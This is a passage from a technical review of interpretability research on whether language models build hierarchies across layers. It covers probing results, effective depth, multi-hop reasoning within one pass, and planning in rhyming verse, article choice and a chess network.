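This is better evidence for a hierarchy than the BERT results, because judging an analogy requires relations between pairs, and judging a pair requires the meanings of its items. However, the gap between pairs and analogies was small, and the longer texts also have longer spans. The scale also leaves out the pipeline's step from grammar to meaning, though Bogdan did test some grammatical distinctions. Past, present and future tense were most readable at layers 3 to 5, the same depth as the meanings of single items. The distinction between simple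 and perfect tenses became more readable up to layer 14 and stayed that way. He considered the grammar results inconclusive, and they don't show that the model finishes processing grammar before it starts processing meaning.

After their peaks, items and most pairs became harder to read. Items became slightly easier to read again in the last few layers, which Bogdan interprets as the model returning to less abstract content to predict the next word.

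Bogdan then added about 100 words of unrelated filler after each text and trained the probes on the last word of the filler. They could still predict the properties of the original items, pairs and analogies well above chance, but their accuracy peaked in deeper layers than before. The properties were as abstract as before, but the model had to carry the information about them to a later position. The depth at which a probe succeeds therefore depends on the token position as well as on the property, and Bogdan accepts that deep layers may compress a lot of earlier text without forming abstractions from it.

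### Two peaks in a larger model

In the larger Llama, which has 80 layers, the readability of pairs and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33. The peaks were clearest in what the layers added to the residual stream. They appeared in all four experiments on pairs and analogies, so they are unlikely to be noise.

A steady hierarchy would give each property one peak. Bogdan suggests that the model may have two hierarchies, an early one that deals with a phrase or sentence and a later one that draws on the wider context. Alternatively, the model may work out a relation, gather information from the rest of the text, and then update the relation. The filler experiments give both ideas some support, because information about text buried under filler became more readable during the dip between the peaks and was most readable around layer 35, near the second peak.

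The result looks a little less strange when the models are compared by relative depth. The larger model's second peak, at 0.31 to 0.41, is close to the smaller model's single peak for pairs, at 0.29 to 0.43, so the extra peak is the earlier one, at 0.15 to 0.20. Bogdan attributes the extra peak to scale, but his larger model had also been trained to follow instructions, and he compared only one model of each size.

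Between about layers 40 and 70 of the larger model, attention outputs that added a lot of readable information about a pair or analogy also tended to alternate with ones that added little. Much the same layers added a lot in each experiment, so neighbouring layers may divide the work. Anyone who samples every fifth layer of such a model could get quite a different curve by starting one layer later.

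Estimates of the boundaries between levels in such models have been very imprecise. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated two boundaries per model from probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and semantic roles. For the 80-layer Llama-3-70B, the 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from layer 3 to layer 62 for the first boundary and from layer 16 to layer 76 for the second. For one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the first boundary was estimated at layer 2 with no measurable uncertainty.

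### Readable grammar and grammatical behaviour

If probes reveal the grammar that a model relies on, models should make fewer grammatical mistakes when probes can recover their grammar more accurately. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first found the layer of each model from which a probe could best reconstruct grammatical trees. This layer was in the first half of most models. They then used a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and counted how often each model gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

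None of the three kinds of probe produced scores that significantly predicted the models' overall accuracy, and the best explained about 5 per cent of the variation. Among the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena, probe scores correlated significantly with accuracy only on the agreement of words like "themselves", and only for two of the probes. That may be a coincidence, because a control probe with no access to syntax also predicted accuracy on one of the phenomena.

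The researchers also checked individual sentences. In a test of whether a verb agrees with its subject, the link between the two words should matter most. On three of four difficult sets, the probe's success at finding that link and the model's success at choosing the right sentence coincided only 40 to 60 per cent of the time in most models.

These results are a serious problem for using probe scores to measure grammatical ability, but they are less damaging to the claim that models use the trees. Two models could both rely on their trees and still differ in how well a linear probe can read them, and one might make more mistakes for reasons unrelated to syntax. Agarwal and colleagues didn't alter the trees inside any model, so they could not test whether a model depended on them. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports a similar mismatch outside grammar. For complex analogies,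 asking a model directly does not always elicit the information that a probe can read from it.

### What survives, and how to test it

Probes can detect surface properties and word identity in earlier layers than most relations between words. In one modern model, they can also detect the meanings of items in earlier layers than relations between pairs. Relations over longer distances tend to become detectable in later layers. These results support the weakest version of the hierarchy claim, that some simple features appear before some complex ones. They give little support for separate stages of grammar and meaning, and the double peak is evidence against a steady increase in abstraction with depth.

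Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn the order in which it computes, but only 19 per cent of the studies in the review by Graichen and colleagues did so. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) is a recent attempt. It identifies tokens whose direction predicts the lengths of the other tokens' vectors. Vectors that point the same way as one of these tokens tend to be short if the token is "repelling" and long if it is "attracting". In the early layers of five models, the repelling tokens were mostly function words, such as "the" and "was". Setting strongly repelling tokens to zero in BERT's early layers cut its accuracy at labelling parts of speech from 91 per cent to below 10, but had little effect on tasks that depend on meaning. Removing strongly attracting tokens from late layers produced the opposite pattern.

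This is the most direct causal support so far for the claim that language models process syntax before meaning, but the two interventions differed in which tokens they removed as well as in the layer. Labelling parts of speech requires labelling every word, including each "the", while judging whether a review is positive may require only one word, such as "amazing". Liu and colleagues compared the results with removing equal numbers of random tokens, but a random selection contains fewer function words. Removing the same words at both depths would be a fairer test.

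Even then, if damaging a layer impaired the task, that would show only that the task needs something there, not whether the layer computes a property or passes on an earlier result. Bogdan's test with animals and foods could be adapted to distinguish these cases. Suppose a model reads about a deer and a leaf, and a probe at layer 10 correctly predicts that the deer would eat the leaf. Researchers could edit the residual stream just before layer 10, replacing the information about the deer's diet with a wolf's but leaving any existing answer in place. If layer 10 compares the animal with the food, the answer it adds to the stream should change to "no". If an earlier layer made the comparison, what layer 10 adds should stay much the same.

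Two more edits would rule out simpler explanations. Changing the leaf to meat as well should turn the answer back to "yes", and replacing the deer's diet with a rabbit's should make no difference. The researchers could then copy only layer 10's altered contribution into an unedited run about the deer and the leaf. If the model answered that the deer would not eat the leaf, it would be using what layer 10 had computed.

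The difficult part is editing the diet without also editing the answer, because copying the whole activation from a sentence about a wolf would also copy the wolf's answer. The comparison may also be spread over several layers, which researchers would then have to treat as a group. The 80-layer Llama would be a good model to try, because the test could show whether layers 25 to 33 compute the relation again or repeat the result from layers 12 to 16.

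## Do later layers build on the results of earlier ones?

In a hierarchy, each level uses what the level below computed. Features can appear in order of complexity without forming a hierarchy, because later layers may make little use of earlier results. Researchers test for this use by changing what an early layer adds to the residual stream and measuring whether later layers then compute anything different. The results for language models seem to disagree. When researchers skip whole layers, the second half of a model appears to build very little on intermediate results, but researchers who edit single concepts find chains of reasoning whose steps happen in order.

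### How many steps fit in one pass

A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Suppose a model has to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out intermediate steps. If it adds, then doubles, then adds 7, the doubling has to happen in a later layer than the first addition, and the last addition in a later layer than the doubling. If a step is whatever one layer can compute from its input, a model with 80 layers can chain at most 80 dependent steps in one pass. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because layer 31 can read from other token positions only what the first 30 layers have put there.

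The model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, which is called chain of thought. Each token it produces becomes input to the next pass, which starts again at layer 1. The model can therefore add reasoning steps for as long as it keeps writing, but it can build only on results that it has put into words.

Many tasks need far fewer steps than the limit allows. The parity of 16 inputs took only 4 layers of gates, and a question that links four facts needs at most four dependent steps, a twentieth of the number of layers in an 80-layer model. A model may also have memorised an answer instead of deriving it. If a model leaves most of its available steps unused, the task may not have needed them.

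### The change halfway through Llama

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared 132 language models and found that deeper ones scored better, even after controlling for width. Yet earlier work had removed half the layers of a model with little effect on its general knowledge score, although its maths score suffered. They therefore concentrated on maths, and ran most of their tests on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level questions.

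They first compared the length of each layer's contribution with that of the stream it was added to. The ratio stayed high through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The growth of the stream alone would cause only a gradual decline.

The direction of the contributions changed at the same point. After an early phase of strengthening what was in the stream, contributions from the rest of the first half of the layers mostly pointed against it, which suggests that those layers were erasing features. From the middle on, the contributions pointed along the stream, suggesting that the layers were strengthening features again. This is weak evidence that the later layers add nothing new, because an update with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the stream still has 96 per cent of its squared length at right angles to it. Csordás and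 colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss new features.

Their main experiment tested dependence directly. They skipped one layer, let the model continue, and calculated for every later layer

change = |c − c′| / |c|,

where c is what that layer adds in a normal run and c′ is what it adds after the skip. A value of 0 means that the later layer did exactly the same as before. They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still register.

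Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers computed a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Skipping late layers still affected the model's predictions about as much as skipping early ones did, so the late layers seem to make separate adjustments to the same prediction. Consistent with this, the logit lens began to match the model's final prediction at about the depth where the other measures changed.

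In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped the layer only up to some token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network now had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. This is the clearest sign that late layers do not produce results for later reuse. It is also to be expected, because the model has to output a token at every position. Anything layer 70 adds at one position can reach later positions only through layers 71 to 80, so information that later tokens will need is best computed early. The result counts against a hierarchy that continues up to the output, but it is compatible with one that ends near the middle.

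Ten prompts is a small sample, and it could not have revealed a chain of reasoning that none of them required. The general pattern did recur in Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters and in two smaller Qwen 3 models, but Qwen 3 32B was different. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous tokens, and the model began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40 of 64. Protein models, which read sequences of amino acids instead of words, show a related pattern. In *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), skipping later layers usually had only a minor effect on the remaining computation, but in the models that don't work from left to right, skipping some early layers also had little effect.

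### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem step by step, a problem with more steps should involve later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score. Like the expected layer in the BERT studies, the score is a weighted average of layer numbers, but each layer is weighted by how much skipping it affects later layers at later tokens, on average. They calculated the score for maths problems at several levels of difficulty and for questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions each link a known number of facts, or "hops". They used 20 examples for each level of difficulty and each number of hops. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

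This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two extra hops might add only two layers to a chain in an 80-layer model, and the score averages over everything else the layers do. The score also leaves out any chain that runs within a single token position. The researchers chose their questions at random, so some of the results may show how the model fails. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B got both the question and all the separate facts right for only 275 of 840 four-hop questions from the same benchmark. A difficult maths problem may also need a longer written solution without needing more steps per token.

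Csordás and colleagues also replaced a token's state with an uninformative average at each layer in turn, to see how deep into the network the model kept using that token. If the model calculated step by step, the numbers for the last step should matter until a later layer than those for the first. In the arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network. But this test would not detect a model that copied all the numbers to the final position by the middle and combined them there in order.

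Csordás and colleagues also compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. If the larger model used its additional layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have had no good match. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the smaller model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

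That reading is reasonable for most of the activations, though it depends on a single pair of models. Any two language models start from tokens and end by predicting the next one, and this alone would favour matches at the same relative depth. New computation would appear in the part of the activations that the best map fails to predict, and the position of the best match is little evidence of how large that part is.

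### Effective depth across sizes and kinds of training

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, December 2025) extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Effective depth is the layer at which a model changes from building features to refining its prediction. The paper located it in three ways: where the layers' contributions start to point along the stream, where the gap between the logit lens and the final prediction falls to half its maximum, and where their top five candidates begin to overlap substantially.

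By the first measure, the change came at a relative depth of 0.69 to 0.75 on GSM8K in the instruction-trained models of all four sizes. Larger models therefore have more effective layers, but the proportion of layers that are effective is about the same. Versions trained to reason at length had no greater effective depth than the models they came from, so Hu and colleagues attribute these versions' better reasoning to longer written solutions. Task difficulty also made little consistent difference to effective depth, from everyday sentence completion through GSM8K to high-school maths contest problems.

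The three measures place the change at different relative depths: 0.73, 0.92 and 0.95 for the instruction-trained 32B model on GSM8K. The first value implies that about a quarter of the network refines the output, and the last implies a twentieth. In one small reasoning model, the second measure placed the change at layer 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The finding that the proportion is similar across models is more secure than any particular value for it.

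### Two facts in one pass

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono. Lennon, who appears in neither the question nor the answer, is called the bridge entity. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied thousands of such two-hop questions, after removing those that a model could answer without the starting entity (here, "Imagine") or without the first relation (here, "performer").

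They read the model's states with a method called Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, after descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then describes what the activation represents. The table shows the average layer at which each stage first appeared when the model answered correctly. The last column gives the layer at which an MLP's contribution first favoured the predicted word over all others. This happened in a minority of cases in most models.

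| Model | Layers | Bridge entity readable at end of first hop | Answer readable at last token | MLP favours predicted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 25.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 22.4 |

In all six models, the bridge entity (Lennon in this example) appeared before the answer. This suggests that a model identifies Lennon at the word "Imagine", passes the result to the last token and looks up his wife there. If so, the remaining layers must contain the information about spouses. A model could contain both facts and still fail because it identified Lennon too late.

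Biran and colleagues tested this by taking the state at a later layer and inserting it at an earlier layer in a second run of the same prompt, so that part of the network processed it again. At least one such insertion produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the questions that a model had got wrong even though it could supply both facts. These figures are upper limits on what a practical method could achieve, because a 32-layer model has 496 combinations of source and destination layers, and a few may give the right answer by chance. The result still fits the explanation that the later layers lack some of the information stored in the earlier ones.

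Longer chains do not show the same order. Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. For four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at its own position at layer 5.6. Two-hop questions showed no such reversal. They suggest that the wording of a question makes some answers likely before the model has worked through the facts.

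An early guess may not determine the model's final answer. Damaging the early layers at the last few tokens strongly affected GPT-J, the weaker of the two models tested, but affected Llama 3 8B much less. The stronger model may therefore guess early but still rely mainly on the slower route. The inversion does mean we can't assume that a model computes entities in the order they become readable.

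### Ordered steps in Claude

The strongest evidence for chains comes from changing an intermediate result and checking whether the answer changes to match. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts that a model could put into words, detected "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

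The direction for "spider" might have partly encoded "8", so swapping the animals would have changed the answer without any second step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth, as expected if the model uses the animal to find the number.

They also gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the final token, 21 reached the top of the lens's list at a relative depth of about 0.71, 42 at about 0.79, and the answer, 49, only in the last few layers. To test whether these numbers affected the model's answer at those depths, they replaced each with another value, one layer at a time. Replacing 21 at about 0.71 changed the answer, but replacing it much earlier or later did not. Replacing 42 or 49 also changed the answer at the depths where each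 had topped the list.

An experiment on the same sum in Sonnet 4.5 shows that the steps depend on one another. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the answer 70 (63 + 7) became much more likely. When they replaced 21 with 63, the model shifted towards 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The model also represented the multiplication as "doubled", and changing this to "tripled" gave 70, the correct result for 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17, the numbers in the first addition, had almost no effect, so the model apparently carried out that step in a form the lens cannot read.

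In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements. Performance on GSM8K problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, as one would expect if writing replaces steps inside the network. However, translation and summarising also got worse, so the damage was not limited to multi-step reasoning. The ablation shows that multi-step answers need this content, but the swaps are better evidence that later steps use the results of earlier ones.

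### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The two-hop results fit what Csordás and colleagues found. In Biran and colleagues' six models, the answer was readable at an average relative depth of 0.38 to 0.51, while the MLPs first favoured the predicted word at 0.62 to 0.87. A model could take both steps in its first half and use much of the second half to turn the answer into a prediction.

The sum in Opus 4.5 is harder to reconcile, because at least two of the steps that depend on earlier ones happen in the second half of the layers. One possible explanation is that the change comes later in Claude than in Llama. In most of the Qwen models, it comes more than 0.8 of the way through the layers on two of Hu and colleagues' measures. A change that late in Claude would leave room for every step except the last.

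The experiments also measure different things. Skipping layers at earlier tokens would not reveal the chain from 21 to 49, because all of it ran at the final token. Skipping a layer at every token should reveal it, but the effect might be faint, since the lens's concepts make up at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. If the part of a late layer's contribution that uses an earlier result made up 4 per cent of the contribution's squared length, losing that part would change the contribution by only √0.04, or 0.2, of its length, even if the answer depended on it entirely. Late layers may use most of their capacity to refine the prediction while a small part of the stream carries a calculation forward. This is the most likely account on present evidence, though the arithmetic evidence comes from very few sums in two models from one company.

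Researchers could settle the matter by running both kinds of experiment on the same model and the same questions. Arithmetic would suit this because they could vary the length of the chain while keeping the number of operations constant. For example, ((a − b) × c) − d and (a − b) × (c − d) both take three operations. The first has three dependent steps, but the second has only two because the model can do both subtractions at once. Longer expressions would allow larger differences in chain length. The researchers would keep only the problems that the model answers correctly without writing out the steps, then replace each intermediate result at every layer to find where it affects the answer.

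If later layers build on earlier results, the final steps should move deeper as the chain gets longer, and replacing one result should change the next in the way arithmetic requires. If the model instead handles every sum with a fixed set of parallel operations, the depths should be the same for both kinds. The depth score should also be calculated on these sums. If it stayed flat while the replacements showed the steps moving deeper, the score would be too coarse to detect chains. The chains would also have to be common in ordinary text to support a hierarchy throughout the second half.

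### Models that use their layers more than once

An ordinary transformer cannot apply a fact stored in layer 10 to a result that first appears in layer 20. A looped model applies the same layers repeatedly, so the second step of a chain can draw on the same knowledge as the first. Looping also raises the limit on dependent steps without adding parameters, since 12 layers applied four times allow up to 48 steps. Biran and colleagues' transplants in effect gave ordinary models a second pass through some of their layers. Vision transformers that reuse a single block can classify images well, but this does not show whether reuse helps with chains of reasoning.

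In a small comparison, Csordás and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and MoEUT, a language model that shares layers across depth, on maths problems. Each model had 244 million parameters. In the examples they examined, MoEUT used more of its depth than the ordinary transformers did, and how much it used seemed to depend more on the problem. Both kinds of model used more layers when they were trained to predict only the answers, not the questions, perhaps because they no longer used capacity to guess unpredictable text.

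Accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems than those in training was less clear-cut:

| | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Looping therefore helped only in combination with the narrower training task. The researchers judged the use of depth by eye from four examples, so the result is preliminary. But they found that every model they trained from scratch on maths, including the ordinary transformers, used deeper layers for later steps. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of problem had only a marginal effect. An ordinary stack of layers can evidently learn to build on its own results. Large language models may do so little of this partly because most of their training consists of predicting text that no chain of reasoning would make predictable.

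## Where plans have been found inside networks

Researchers have located plans in networks that write rhyming verse, choose between "a" and "an", play chess and solve box-pushing puzzles. The strongest version of the hierarchy view implies that plans should appear in a network's last layers, which would have been a poor guide to where most of these were found.

### When a predicted word is a plan

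A model can represent a later word without planning it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the future tokens from the model's activations, but counting in twos doesn't require planning.

A model's representation of a later word is a plan only if it affects the words in between as well as the later word itself. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". Deleting its representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might stop the model from producing "Austin" later, but it would still produce "is", so the representation isn't a plan.

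In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned this requirement into a test for single features. A feature at a given layer and token position must encode a future token and influence the text before that token. It encodes the token if the model's output step, applied to the feature's direction, ranks that token near the top. To test its influence, the researchers subtract the feature's direction from the residual stream and have the model regenerate the text. The next token and at least one token between it and the planned one must change, and the planned token must disappear. If the feature has an effect only at the position just before the planned token, they call it improvisation.

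The researchers applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, using 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-trained version had solved. They classified the model's behavior as planning on 13 tasks, improvisation on 11, and neither on the other 36. In one task, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. A feature for "sort" appeared at layer 17, at the tab that begins the first line of code. The model then wrote "digits" and sorted the list. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model began the program differently and never sorted anything.

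In two other examples, the earliest planning feature was in layer 0, the first layer. One of these is hard to accept, which weakens them as evidence against searching late. To compute the nth tetrahedral number, the model used a formula containing (n + 2), and the researchers traced its plan to write the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. Judging by the format of the paper's prompts, the model had by then read only a short preamble and "Write a function to find", not the name of the thing to find. A model that reads from left to right can't plan a formula for a number it hasn't read about yet. Removing the feature did change the program, so the test can evidently pick up features that affect later text for reasons other than planning.

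### Rhymes at the end of the first line

Rhyming couplets are the best-studied case. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Nainani and colleagues recount that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line ended with "a powerful habit" instead, so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

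The Anthropic team also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. When they varied the position of the injection in one poem, it worked only at the newline. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some plans.

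In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They used five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. The prompts in a pair differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activation at one layer and one token position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, then counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear".

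In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, copying the activation at the last word worked well in the early layers but much less well from around layer 30. Copying the activation at the newline began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63 per cent success in layer 33. The information that controls the rhyme therefore moves from the word to the newline about halfway through the network. The 63 per cent is a rough estimate, because the rate at that layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across the five pairs. The newline's effect was 85 to 95 per cent in layers 30 to 40 when measured with a second method that used much more data.

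No other model showed this move. The table gives the percentage of completions that used the new rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activations of all layers at once at one position.

| Model | Last word of first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information about the rhyming word at the newline, but a linear probe would not have revealed this. In the largest model of each of the three families, a probe predicted the rhyming word much better from the newline than from the first token of the second line.

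Ma and Rui traced the transfer of rhyme information from the last word to the newline in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, they replaced only these heads' outputs with those produced from the altered last word. The new rhyme appeared in 57 per cent of completions, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed the mechanism.

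### Does the rest of the line prepare for the rhyme?

Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results don't show whether the earlier words lead up to it. An intervention that succeeds at the last word in an early layer is also weak evidence of planning, because it is almost the same as typing a different word into the prompt.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested for preparation in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a planned rhyme, they calculated

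v = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme),

and added v to the model's state at a single token near the end of the first line. For example, a first line about a house built of "reddish brick" normally led to "enduring every trick". With the vector for "-ain" added, the model favoured "enduring sun and rain".

They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. If the second line leads up to a rhyme in "-ain", the model should often produce one even without knowing that the text is a couplet. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The topic could explain part of this, since a first line about the night makes a second line about stars more likely, and that line might naturally end in "light". The steered lines help to rule this out, because their first lines kept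 their original topics, yet the models completed the second lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the old one.

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters, but the last word of the first line was the only position where steering worked in all the models, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in the middle layers. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 passed information about the rhyme from the end of the first line to the words of the second. In four couplets, changing only these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering. Even small models may therefore choose words that lead to a rhyme, but few seem to store the rhyme at a separate position such as the newline.

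Other tests give weaker evidence that small models plan. Gemma-2-2B completed the line about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met both of their conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the word.

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the new second line made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original line did. They also found a mechanism that needs no stored plan, in which features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. This would explain why changing the newline had almost no effect in Ma and Rui's Qwen3 models. These results don't completely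 rule out preparation, because Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule missed many of the rhyme features, so they replaced only some of them.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the plan appears to be for a particular word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens detected "fight" in intermediate layers, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", "coming" changed to "morning" and the line ended in "morning light". Both endings rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the planned word but kept the rhyme. This is only one example, and a direction for "light" might favour "morning" by association, without planning.

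### Choosing "a" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a cleaner test, because "an" has no particular connection in meaning to the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to choose the article based on a noun it has not yet written.

The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, whereas the two smallest models always produced "a". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that promoted "an". Switching off the planning features made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly produced "a", making these features five times as strong greatly raised the probability of "an". Strengthening random features did not help.

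Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly, through a learned association. When they strengthened these features while holding all the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker and often went the wrong way, so most of the influence must pass through later features that select the article.

Planning of this kind improved gradually with scale. The smallest models seldom had planning features active. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer of them active when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an". In a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left, which is the information needed to plan the verb, but they didn't use it to choose the verb and wrote "there are 1 dog".

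Maar and colleagues report that steering at the end of a question changed the article in all 23 of their models, including the smallest. This is weaker evidence of planning, because the steering vectors came from average activations before answers such as "an eye" and "a heart". These vectors could encode the article as well as the noun, so the noun may not have caused the change.

The plan for "accountant" and the choice of "an" arise at the same token position, so the noun has to be represented in an early enough layer for later layers to use it in choosing the article. The last layer's state has to produce "an", so a search there would be more likely to find the article than the planned noun.

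### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Researchers have also studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. The network is a transformer that keeps a vector for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model keeps one for each word. The square where a piece will land is therefore a natural place to represent a future move.

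In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board on which the first move was no longer good. They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time.

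In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) began to matter, and in the late layers the landing square of the first move (g6) mattered most. At layer 10, replacing the activation on the third move's square reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square had an average effect of 0.55.

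One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Removing that connection reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained network. Leela therefore has a plan, in the sense that it represents a future action that affects the action leading to it. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour looking ahead, so the results don't show that Leela plans in every position.

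*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, where the signal was weaker. Leela also seems to consider more than one line of play. When Cruz corrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another. Probe accuracy for future moves rose with depth but dropped sharply at the last layer, so probing only that layer would have greatly underestimated how far ahead the network looks.

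Leela's playing strength still depends heavily on the late layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to get a move from every layer, then had the resulting players compete. The players' ratings rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1,117 after layer 11, but reached 2,268 at the output. Researchers who used playing strength to locate the planning would have searched the last three layers.

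The last layers of a network can override a plan. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which some intermediate layer chose the right move but the final output did not. Some of these early successes could be luck, since a puzzle counted if any one intermediate layer chose correctly. But in 63 per cent of the puzzles, the network still chose the right move after the last layer's attention step, so the final MLP must have changed it. The landing square of the third move also had an unusually large effect in these puzzles, and probes could still identify the move with up to 79 per cent accuracy.

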